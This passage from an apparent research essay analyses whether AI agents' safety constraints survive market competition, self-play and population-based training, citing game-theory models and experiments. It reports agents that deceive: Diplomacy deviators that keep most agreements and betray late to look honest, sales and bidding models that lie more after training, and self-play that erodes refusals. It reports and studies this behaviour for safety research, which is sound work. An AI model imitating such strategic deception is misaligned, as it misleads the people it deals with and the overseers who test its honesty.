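In the trust example, partners can walk away. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how important this is. Its model is a direct response to Hendrycks. People choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Each person then meets a random stranger, sees which AI the stranger chose, and plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma.

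Some of the people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an extra value of 3 on mutual cooperation, they cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do so. Cooperation requires at least half of the population to be conditional cooperators without the moral AI, but just over a sixth with it, because some of them choose the moral AI and others then feel safe cooperating with them.

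But selfish people can also see who is using the moral AI, and they defect against its users. For example, suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In the model, 60% of them choose the moral AI. Conditional cooperators earn an average of 1.16 and selfish people earn 1.8. If people with higher payoffs pass on their preferences more often, conditional cooperators decline towards a sixth of the population, and demand for the moral AI disappears. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating". Their conclusion is much like Hendrycks's, but their reasoning is almost the opposite, since people want the product because of the constraint.

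In this model, selection acts on human preferences, which may change much more slowly than AI products do. The model has no timescale in years. In the meantime, people would have a reason to buy constrained agents, which we would not expect from Hendrycks's argument.

Ao and Wu then let people refuse a match after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to match with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise everyone would refuse to match with them. Everyone earns 3, so selfishness has no advantage. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, so the right to refuse makes this outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

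They also find that a constraint that occasionally fails can stay in demand with fewer conditional cooperators than a perfect one needs. If the moral AI fails to bind its user 10% of the time, and everyone knows this, the share of conditional cooperators below which demand disappears falls from 16.7% to about 15.5%. Others still cooperate with the AI's users, who now sometimes have a chance to defect. A developer that listens only to its customers might therefore leave the flaw unfixed. Poor visibility raises the threshold, to about 20.8% if people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time.

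### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can also spread through assortment, even when agents can't see each other's types. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) lists assortment and commitment as the two main mechanisms economists have found for keeping social preferences stable.

The simplest case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, while a defector pays and gives nothing. Let *x* be the share of cooperators, and let *r* measure assortment, from 0 for random meetings to 1 if agents meet only their own type. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. Their average payoffs are:

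cooperator: *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − *c*

defector: *b*(1 − *r*)*x*

Cooperators earn *rb* − *c* more than defectors on average, so they do better whenever assortment times benefit exceeds cost. Suppose that *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *r* is 0.3 and half of the population cooperates. Cooperators then meet other cooperators 65% of the time and earn an average of 1.6, while defectors meet cooperators 35% of the time and earn 1.4. The difference does not depend on the share of cooperators, so even a few cooperators could spread.

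Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, extend this from fixed behaviour to preferences. Their players weigh two things when choosing an action *x* against a partner's action *y*. One is their own payoff, π(*x*, *y*). The other is π(*x*, *x*), the payoff they would get if their partner did the same as they do:

utility = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

The weight κ is the degree of morality. At 0, the player is purely selfish, and at 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull prove that the evolutionarily stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, even though players can't see each other's preferences. When players meet at random, assortment is zero, so pure selfishness is stable.

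In a working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) apply the result to the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula gives no cooperation while assortment is below a quarter, and constant cooperation once it reaches two thirds. In between, the stable type cooperates some of the time, for example in two deals out of three when assortment is one half. This agent has a moral preference but no safety constraint, since it still defects in a third of its deals. Moderate assortment may therefore favour agents that cooperate more than selfish ones do, but not agents that follow a strict rule.

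Alger and Weibull expect assortment among people because relatives, neighbours and people with similar values tend to interact with each other. AI agents that run on the same weights are a little like relatives. But if a constraint exists only in the system prompt, two agents can have identical weights while only one is constrained. Whether the constraint is an advantage then depends on how often constrained agents meet each other, not on how often they meet copies of the same model.

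Agents could also create assortment by choosing their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that players who favour their own kind can come to recognise and match with one another without being sorted in advance. AI agents would need to be free to choose their partners and have some sign of which others have the constraint, so the problem of visibility applies here too.

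### Repetition, reputation and groups

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the condition under which each of five mechanisms lets cooperation evolve in the donation game. The last column applies these conditions to AI agents.

| Mechanism | Condition | If *b* is 4 times *c* | What AI agents would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness > *c*/*b* | Above 1/4 | Frequent dealings with copies that share the constraint |
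| Direct reciprocity | Chance of another round > *c*/*b* | Above 1/4 | Repeated meetings and a memory of them |
| Indirect reciprocity | Chance of knowing the other's reputation > *c*/*b* | Above 1/4 | A lasting identity and a shared record |
| Network reciprocity | Average number of neighbours < *b*/*c* | Fewer than 4 | A small, stable set of partners |
| Group selection | 1 + *n*/*m* < *b*/*c* | *n* below 3*m* | Copying of whole teams |

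In the last row, *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups.

Direct reciprocity favors cooperation when another round is likely enough. Suppose that two agents each cooperate for as long as the other does, with a 50% chance of another round each time. They play two rounds on average and earn 3 per round, for a total of 6. An agent that defects at once gets 4 and then nothing. If the chance of another round is only 20%, the cooperators average 3.75 in total, so defecting earns more. A high enough chance of another round protects cooperation that is already common, but a single reciprocator among defectors loses its first donation to each of them and gets nothing back.

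Reciprocity also requires an agent to withhold something from partners that behave badly. Many safety constraints allow this. For example, an agent that never lies can still stop trading with a liar. But an agent that must keep helping whoever exploits it can't protect itself this way.

Reputation lets agents benefit from good behaviour towards partners they will never meet again. As in the trust example, others must be able to identify trustworthy agents, but here they do so from an agent's record rather than on sight. If buyers and suppliers don't share their experiences, others can't learn that record and the benefit is lost.

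The network condition depends on the game. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, trace the rule to Ohtsuki and colleagues, but also cite Hauert and Doebeli's finding that spatial structure can inhibit cooperation in some games. In any case, the rule calls for few neighbours, and an agent that trades with thousands of suppliers has far more.

Under group selection, defectors do better within each group, but groups with more cooperators grow and divide faster. With 20 groups of at most 10 agents, selection favors cooperation only if the recipient's gain is more than 1.5 times the cooperator's loss. With 10 groups of up to 200, the gain must be more than 21 times the loss. A company that runs many small teams of agents and copies the best team could produce this kind of selection. If it instead copies the highest earner within each team, it rewards agents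 that take advantage of their teammates.

### Imitators, new names and crowds

If partners reward a visible sign of honesty, cheats can display it, collect the benefits and then defect. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) identifies this as a weakness of models with visible preferences. In the trust example, a good imitation lowers *q*, and honesty loses its advantage once *q* falls below one half.

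In their basic model, Ao and Wu avoid the problem by assuming that a selfish person can display the moral AI only by using it, and that the AI does prevent defection. Current technology offers much less assurance. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with information such as its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu note that the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. They also cite studies that identify AI systems, imperfectly, by the style of their output. Style may reveal which model an agent uses, but a supplier needs to know whether that particular agent can lie.

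Computer programs could, in principle, make stronger commitments than people. Ao and Wu cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz, in which players submit programs that can read one another before acting. These programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But the result is difficult to apply to a language model, because reading its billions of weights does not show whether it will keep a promise.

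A financial penalty can work without anyone reading the program. Han describes models in which players propose a deal and agree that whoever breaks it must pay compensation. If the compensation is large enough, players who make false commitments lose their advantage. With the payoffs in the trust example, the compensation must exceed 2, provided that everyone who cheats pays it. But as Schelling notes, a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to make a deal. Most AI agents own nothing, so an owner or provider would have to guarantee the payment.

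Some breaches leave no clear evidence. Schelling gives the example of a person who sells a vote in a secret election. The buyer cannot see how the person voted and may have to pay according to who wins. Similarly, a supplier who suspects a buying agent of leaking its prices can see that a competitor has undercut it, but the competitor may have guessed well.

Reputation fails more directly when a cheat can easily take a new name after every deal. If partners rely only on past records, *q* then falls to zero. A fee of 2.5 for each new name would reduce the cheat's earnings per deal from 5 to 2.5, while an honest agent that keeps one name for 100 deals would pay only 0.025 per deal. Another remedy, which follows from Schelling's advice to build trust through a series of small bargains, is to limit newcomers to small deals, so that an agent that keeps changing its name never reaches the large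 ones.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. When two agents trade, either can refuse to deal with a cheat without harming anyone else. In a public goods game with 100 members, an agent that stops contributing to punish one cheat also hurts the other 98. Each agent also gains little from its own contributions. If the organizer doubles the pot and divides it equally, each token returns only 0.02 tokens to its giver. A constraint against overusing a shared resource would therefore be hard to sustain in a large group unless somebody could exclude or fine individual agents.

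Trust is even less useful in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the players have no joint gain to protect.

### When the people protected are outside the deal

All of these mechanisms reward an agent for how it treats the other players, but not automatically for how it treats anyone else, and they can make it treat outsiders worse.

Two selling agents that keep their prices high together, for example, are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A fully moral agent in Alger and Weibull's sense chooses the price that would give the sellers the highest payoff if both charged it. This is the high price, because π does not include the buyers' losses. Repeated interaction and a good reputation among sellers would also protect the cartel.

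Visibility alone does not give an advantage to an agent that refuses to break into a stranger's server. Suppose an agent earns 3 if it refuses and 5 if it breaks in. The customer may know exactly what each agent will do and still prefer the one that breaks in. Partners recognise that agent every time, so *q* is 1, but none of them turn it away, and it still earns 5.

A marketplace could refuse on the stranger's behalf by admitting only agents that pass a test for the constraint. If an excluded agent earns 1, the earlier calculation applies, so the test must catch more than half of the agents that would break in. But the marketplace also earns money from successful agents, so it needs its own reason to exclude those that would break in, such as a law that makes it pay for the damage.

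## Constraints under self-play and population-based training

Developers also make agents compete during training, before the agents are sold. Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Population-based training runs many agents in parallel and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Self-play is a form of adaptation, since only one agent changes, while population-based training adds selection. Both are useful for studying constraints because developers specify exactly what can vary, what an agent inherits and what gets it copied.

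### The two algorithms

Self-play in a game such as chess repeats four steps:

1. Put the current agent, or a mix of its recent versions, in every seat.
2. Play many games.
3. Adjust the agent's weights so that the moves it made in winning games become more likely.
4. Start again with the adjusted agent.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* why self-play works better than training against an expert. A beginner that played only grandmasters would never win, so it would have no reward to learn from. If it plays a copy of itself, it wins about half the time at every level of skill.

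Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the second method to tune training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. In a typical version, every agent goes through this loop:

1. *Step.* Training adjusts the agent's weights under its current settings.
2. *Evaluate.* The program scores the agent, for example by its average reward over the last ten games.
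3. *Ready.* After enough training, the agent becomes eligible for replacement.
4. *Copy.* If the agent ranks in the bottom 20%, it takes over the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. *Perturb.* The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

Population-based training meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Training and perturbation supply variation, copying supplies heredity, and the ranking determines which models are copied. It is breeder selection because people choose the score used for the ranking. That score can differ from what training maximises. For example, when the method trained translation models, it copied them according to a standard measure of translation quality that ordinary training could not maximise directly.

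Unconstrained agents spread much faster under copying by rank than in the earlier replicator example. Suppose one of 30 agents loses a constraint and then reliably scores highest. In each round, the bottom six agents copy random members of the top six, so the number of unconstrained agents grows on average from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26 and then 30. They take over in about seven rounds whether their advantage is 5% or 50%, while in the replicator example they needed about 90 generations to reach half the population. But the scores have to be accurate enough to reveal the advantage, and over ten games luck can easily hide a difference of 5%.

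### Where a constraint can sit

| Where the constraint sits | What training can do to it | What copying can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| A ban in every agent's action set | Nothing, since the agent can never try the action | Nothing, since every agent has the same ban |
| A penalty with a fixed weight | Teach the agent to pay it when a breach is worth more | Spread agents that find profitable breaches |
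| A penalty whose weight the program can alter | The same | Lower the weight, if breaches raise the score |
| A habit stored in the agent's weights | Wear it away | Spread whatever habits the winners have |

The program enforces a ban by setting the probability of the forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses. Selection cannot remove the ban if every agent in the population has it, no matter how much it lowers their performance. But the ban covers only the action, not its effects, so a purchasing agent that cannot send a false quote may still learn to mislead with a true one.

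A penalty is weaker because it creates only a preference, and it is easier to lose if the program can change its weight. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used such weights to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result after five minutes gave too little guidance. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards and penalties for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged by an opponent. When one agent copied another, the program sometimes raised or lowered these values by 20%. The program chose which agents to copy based only on their chance of winning.

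Those penalties helped the agents win, so selection did not work against them. It could work against a penalty for a foul that helps an agent win. Suppose winning is worth 1 to an agent, a foul raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the penalty for a foul is 0.2. The foul is worth 0.1, less than the penalty, so the agent plays fair. After three cuts of 20% the penalty is 0.102, and the agent still plays fair. A fourth cut brings it to 0.082, and the agent starts to foul, wins more often and gets copied. The first three cuts brought no advantage and could only happen by chance. The fourth is hard to reverse, because any descendant whose penalty rises above 0.1 stops fouling, loses more games and disappears.

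The developer can prevent this by not letting the program change the penalty's weight, or by giving a score of zero to every agent that fouls. The second remedy selects against only those fouls that the scoring program detects.

### Why a restriction cannot help in a two-player zero-sum game

In the previous section, some constraints paid for themselves because other players responded to them. That cannot happen between two skilled players in a zero-sum game. To see why, take a player's *guaranteed value*, the highest average payoff it can secure whatever its opponent does. Let *X* be all the ways in which the player can mix its actions, and let *u*(*x*, *y*) be its average payoff when it plays the mix *x* and its opponent plays *y*. Then *x* guarantees the worst of these payoffs:

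*g*(*x*) = min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

The guaranteed value is the largest *g*(*x*) in *X*. A constraint removes some mixes and leaves a smaller set, *X′*. It doesn't change *g*(*x*) for any mix that remains, so:

max of *g* over *X′* ≤ max of *g* over *X*

This holds in every game, but in most games players can earn more than their guaranteed value. Schelling's house buyer did so because the seller also wanted a sale. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent that plays perfectly holds the player to the guaranteed value, so a restriction cannot improve the result. The result stays the same if the player has an optimal mix of actions that excludes the forbidden one. Against a weak opponent, a restriction might still help, for example by ruling out a blunder.

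Rock-paper-scissors shows how large the cost can be. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose that one player may not play Paper, and plays Rock with probability *p* and Scissors otherwise. Its average payoffs are:

- against Rock: *p* − 1
- against Paper: 1 − 2*p*
- against Scissors: *p*

The opponent will choose whichever is lowest. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the player does best where they are equal, at *p* = 2/3. It should play Rock two thirds of the time and Scissors one third, which guarantees it an average of −1/3 per game. Without the ban, it could play each action a third of the time and guarantee an average of 0, so the constraint lowers its guaranteed average by a third of a point per game.

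If this player is trained by pure self-play, its opponent is a copy, so neither side can play Paper. Rock beats Scissors and nothing beats Rock, so both learn to play Rock every time. All their games are ties and the average payoff is 0, as it would be without the ban. Someone who looked only at these results would conclude that the constraint did not hurt the player's performance.

When an outsider plays Paper, the trained agent loses every game and gets −1 instead of the −1/3 it could have guaranteed. Two thirds of that loss comes from training against the wrong opponents. A developer who plans to release a constrained agent into a mixed population should therefore train it against unconstrained agents.

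A weakness in the Capture the Flag agents appeared in a similar way. The agents beat strong human players in a tournament, and then two professional game testers played against them repeatedly on one fixed map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only a quarter of the time. These agents had no safety constraint, so the result doesn't show how much one would reduce performance. It does suggest that agents can play thousands of games within a population without exploiting a weakness they share.

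### Evolving a motive for restraint

In a social dilemma, restraint can make everyone better off. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether population-based training would produce such restraint in 50 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In the other, Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks them all destroys its food supply.

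Some agents had a small "reward network" that gave them an extra internal reward based on how well all five players were doing. For example, it could reward an agent for other players' success. Ordinary training changed how the agents played, while population-based training slowly changed the reward networks. It added 0.1 to their weights or subtracted 0.1 from them, instead of multiplying, so a motive could change sign as well as shrink.

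The program grouped agents either by random matching or by assortative matching, which ranked them by how much they had recently cooperated and put similar agents together. In both cases, it chose which agents to copy based on each agent's own apples, minus penalties. In a third design, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and the program copied that network according to the group's total.

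| Design | Group result in Cleanup | Group result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network, random matching | About 0 | About 400 |
| No reward network, assortative matching | No better | No better |
| Own reward network, random matching | No better | Moderately better |
| Own reward network, assortative matching | Very high | Very high |
| Shared reward network, random matching | Very high | Very high |

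Under random matching, the reward networks mostly evolved to be selfish, as the theory of assortment predicts. More surprisingly, assortment had no effect by itself, probably because agents without a reward network had no lasting motive to cooperate and ordinary training kept returning them to selfish play.

Both successful designs need an organiser with unusual powers. The matchmaking program measured cleaning directly, so agents could not fake it. The shared network did not need that measurement, but someone had to give every agent in the group the same motive and judge that motive by the group's result. A company can do this with its own agents but not with a competitor's.

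These agents evolved motives rather than constraints, since nothing stopped them from picking the last apple. No published study appears to have made constrained agents compete with otherwise identical unconstrained ones under population-based training. Researchers could easily run one by banning half of the 30 Capture the Flag agents from a useful move, letting copies inherit the ban, and counting how many agents still had it at the end.

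### Keeping and breaking agreements in Diplomacy

Agents that keep a limit compete more directly with agents that break it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate before moving simultaneously. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let trained agents sign contracts for the next turn. A contract lists the actions that each of two players may take, and an agent that keeps it sets the probability of all its other actions to zero. Some contracts were peace agreements, and others specified both players' exact moves.

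Agents that could sign binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. Agents that could make peace agreements won up to 56% more often. This is consistent with the zero-sum result, because two of seven players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

The researchers then let some agents break contracts. These "deviators" signed contracts, assumed their partners would keep them, and picked whichever move looked best. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

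Punishment changed this. "Sanctioning" agents kept their own contracts, but once a partner broke one, they spent the rest of the game trying to lower that partner's chance of winning as well as raise their own. When most players were sanctioning agents, they won more often than the deviators. Refusing to negotiate with a deviator was a weaker defence and sometimes left the deviator ahead.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until a betrayal would gain a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. This agent honoured 99.8% of its peace agreements and won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. In games where it broke an agreement, it first did so on turn 82 of about 101, on average. It would appear almost perfectly honest on a test that counted kept promises, even though it broke its agreements when the other agents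 were least able to respond.

Nobody copied the winners in these experiments, and the agents' underlying networks stayed fixed. If somebody had copied agents in proportion to their wins, a steady advantage of 1.7% would have taken the tuned deviator from 1% of the population to half in about 270 generations. But the advantage would probably not stay steady. Punishing deviators hurts the punisher more as deviators become common, and Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents may then do better if they stop punishing. Sanctioning therefore slows the spread of broken promises but may not stop it.

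### Foragers with no one choosing among them

Unlike Wang's experiment, where people chose the score, the simulated world in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) has no score, which makes it closer to ecosystem selection. Up to 1,000 agents live on a grid and eat food that grows back next to other food. An agent that keeps its energy high enough for 140 time steps leaves a slightly altered copy of itself on the same square. Agents die of hunger or old age, and the world runs for a million steps without a reset.

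In three of the five runs, the system collapsed after several generations. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, some agents travelled in straight lines and ate what they passed, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. Of the 50 evolved agents the researchers tested alone, 9 were less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce.

When reproduction was switched on in this test, newcomers appeared and competed for the food. Average consumption rose at first, but later the agents spread out and slowed down again. The agents adjusted their behavior within their lifetimes, which their networks' memory made possible, rather than evolving to be greedier over generations. The result still shows how restraint differs from a constraint, because these foragers gave up their restraint, at least for a while, when competitors arrived.

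Hamon and colleagues suggest that kin selection may have helped restraint evolve. Offspring start life beside their parents, so an agent that spares some food often leaves it to its own descendants. Software agents don't have descendants nearby unless somebody sets up their environment that way. Only two runs survived, so it is also hard to say how often restraint would evolve even in this world.

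### Language models trained by self-play

In self-play for language models, one model often both sets problems and solves them. In Absolute Zero, for example, a model invents coding tasks, attempts them and receives rewards for both roles. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models before and after this training and found that all of them became less safe. In the two models they followed through 200 training steps, the decline was gradual and cumulative.

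In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured a similar decline in three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with a related method that improves mathematical reasoning. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps.

The models did not lose these refusals through competition, and refusing probably did not reduce their reward during training, since coding and mathematics problems give little occasion to refuse. Most likely, training changed weights on which the refusals also depended, and no reward restored them. The evidence for this is indirect, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified account of why such training loops degrade. In any case, a constraint can disappear even when it creates no disadvantage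 for selection to act on, which the payoff calculations in earlier sections would not predict.

Liu, Fu and Ho also tested a remedy. Before training, they identified the features in each model that contribute most to refusals, which made up less than 2% of the total. They then penalised changes to those features while the rest of the model trained freely. This preserved much more of the models' safety, with little loss of ability, and worked better than rewarding safe answers. The researchers set the penalty's weight themselves. If population-based training could change that weight and chose which models to copy by ability alone, it would favour lower weights even if the penalty reduced ability only slightly.

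These studies measured harmful behaviour, not honesty. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that bidding agents drifted towards deception, but those agents rewrote their own instructions while their weights stayed fixed.

Self-play can also improve safety when the players compete over it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both an attacker that tries to provoke a harmful answer and a defender that tries to avoid giving one. The defender also loses points for refusing harmless requests, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

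Their theoretical argument again uses the guaranteed value. In a simplified version of the game, a defender that always refuses scores zero whatever the attacker tries, so the defender's guaranteed value is at least zero. If both sides play perfectly, no attack can push the defender's score below zero, which is the threshold for a safe answer. The guarantee is only as reliable as the scoring model, and real training may never reach perfect play.

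In practice, safety improved in all five trained models. Defenders trained against a fixed set of attacks handled those attacks well but new ones less well, much like the player without Paper that had practised only against itself. The Llama models in the attacker-and-defender experiment also became somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which describes another self-play method for safety, calls the balance between safety and usefulness a continuing challenge. A developer who compared such a Llama model before and after safety training only on ordinary instructions would release the earlier, less safe version.

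## Language models trained or revised to beat rivals

A firm that sells through AI agents can train its model to write more like the messages customers prefer, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after a lost sale. Both methods adapt an agent using feedback, whereas a market can select among agents that receive no feedback, as customers drive out the weaker ones. Most experiments on adaptation measure honesty. Agents usually became less honest when competing, but agents without rivals did too, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributes.

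### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

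For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, read both and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* makes the majority's choice more likely, along with the reasoning that the model wrote before it.
- *Text feedback* does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

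The losing message was always another draft by the same model, so no rival took part in the training. After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of harmful messages and, in brackets, the trained model's win rate in percentage points above 50%.

| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
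|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.1) | 1.27% (+0.5) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.3) | 2.60% (+5.9) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.4) | 7.23% (+3.0) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.2) | 6.41% (+4.9) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+2.4) | 29.87% (+3.0) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+4.2) | 24.97% (+4.9) |
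| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.4) | 4.79% (+7.5) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.8) | 5.53% (+2.4) |
| Harmful encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.4) | 1.86% (+7.5) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+2.8) | 1.37% (+2.4) |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but some of the increases were large only in relative terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, which amounts to about five more pitches with false claims in 1,024. Its win rate barely changed, from 50% to 50.08%.

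The experiment's best-known figures are those in its abstract, which pairs some results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback: 7.5 points more wins, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more harmful encouragement.

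The abstract also compares gains in percentage points with relative increases in harm, which makes the harms look larger. On social media, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 points (a 15% relative increase) and its disinformation by 3.1 points (189%).

El and Zou report a strong correlation between performance and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case has at most three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. In sales, comparing the two models shows the opposite pattern. Llama's performance rose by about six points with a small relative increase in misrepresentation, while Qwen's barely rose with a large one.

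Llama's social media posts are a clear exception, because disinformation fell under both methods while the model won more often. Llama started with nearly five times Qwen's rate of disinformation, but after text feedback their rates were close, at 5.5% and 4.8%. The training may have moved both models towards the amount of made-up content this audience preferred, though two models are too few to be sure.

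### How much of the gain came from dishonesty

Training can increase both wins and false claims without the false claims causing the wins. For Llama's text-feedback model, misrepresentation in sales rose by 0.32 percentage points, while the win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, these pitches would account for only 0.16 points of that rise. By the same calculation, the extra disinformation in Qwen's social media posts accounts for at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point rise in its win rate.

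Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as livelier writing or vaguer exaggeration. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned soft silicone, which was not in the product description. GPT-4o was looking for claims like the one about silicone. If exaggerations like "high-quality materials" also win sales, a strict rule of honesty would reduce sales by more than the calculation suggests.

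A rule against clear falsehoods might put a seller at little disadvantage, because the seller could discard any winning pitch that contained a false claim and train its model on the rest. El and Zou suggest using their tests similarly during training, but warn that separate tests cannot cover every kind of misconduct. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 sampled messages, and agreement was lowest for harmful encouragement.

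El and Zou also tested the trained model's pitches on real people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one by Llama after text feedback and one by the untrained model, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that people rewarded false claims, which GPT-4o found in only 2.6% of this model's pitches.

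The experiment also stops at the purchase. A real customer who orders a silicone case and receives a plastic one may return it, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could not learn from a bad purchase. According to the theory of visible constraints, honesty has the least protection in this setting, because partners cannot recognise a cheat and never meet it again.

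The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life stories. Average gains in win rate were mostly larger than before, but harm increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, while election disinformation stayed the same on average and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. Training for approval reinforces whatever the audience likes, whether or not it is harmful.

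Companies that provide models can limit such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini for the election task through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected it, although an election campaign could still use an open model. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt without changes to its model's weights. Ying and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for jobs in 50 scenarios and then revise their own instructions based on the result. Each bidder had a private profile of its true costs, skills and delivery time. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders wrote. It also played an auditor, which compared the bidders' statements with their profiles but did not share its findings with the client.

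In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior bidder needs only 10 days but charges $6,500. The researchers designed such trade-offs to give agents a reason to lie. But neither bidder can honestly offer to meet both terms, which weakens the researchers' claim that agents used deception even where honesty remained viable.

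The six models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. After a session, the agent analysed why it had won or lost and wrote an updated strategy. In the neutral condition, it was free to change its approach. The following averages are for bidders without explicit permission to lie.

| Average of six models | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 6% | 37% |
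| Sessions with at least one lie | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contain a lie | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

All six models lied in a larger share of their turns after revision, though they had already lied in most sessions before it. The number of false claims rose by only about a tenth, while the win rate rose sixfold. The agents may have learned to lie more effectively or just to write better bids.

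Much of the increase in wins could also come from the format, if the revised agents competed in the five-round sessions that the revision procedure uses. The "before" figures are for single bids, where the client usually chose neither bidder. When unrevised agents debated over several rounds, one of the two nearly always won, so the average win rate was about 50%.

The measures of lying are also inconsistent. When a session has only one turn, the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of turns with a lie, but for Qwen's single bids without permission to lie, they are 88% and 52%. The change goes in the same direction for every model, but its exact size is less certain.

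Permission to lie made little difference to who won. In single bids, where the client could not check a model's claims, all six models lied in a larger share of turns when permitted to, but none won more than 12% of its contests.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

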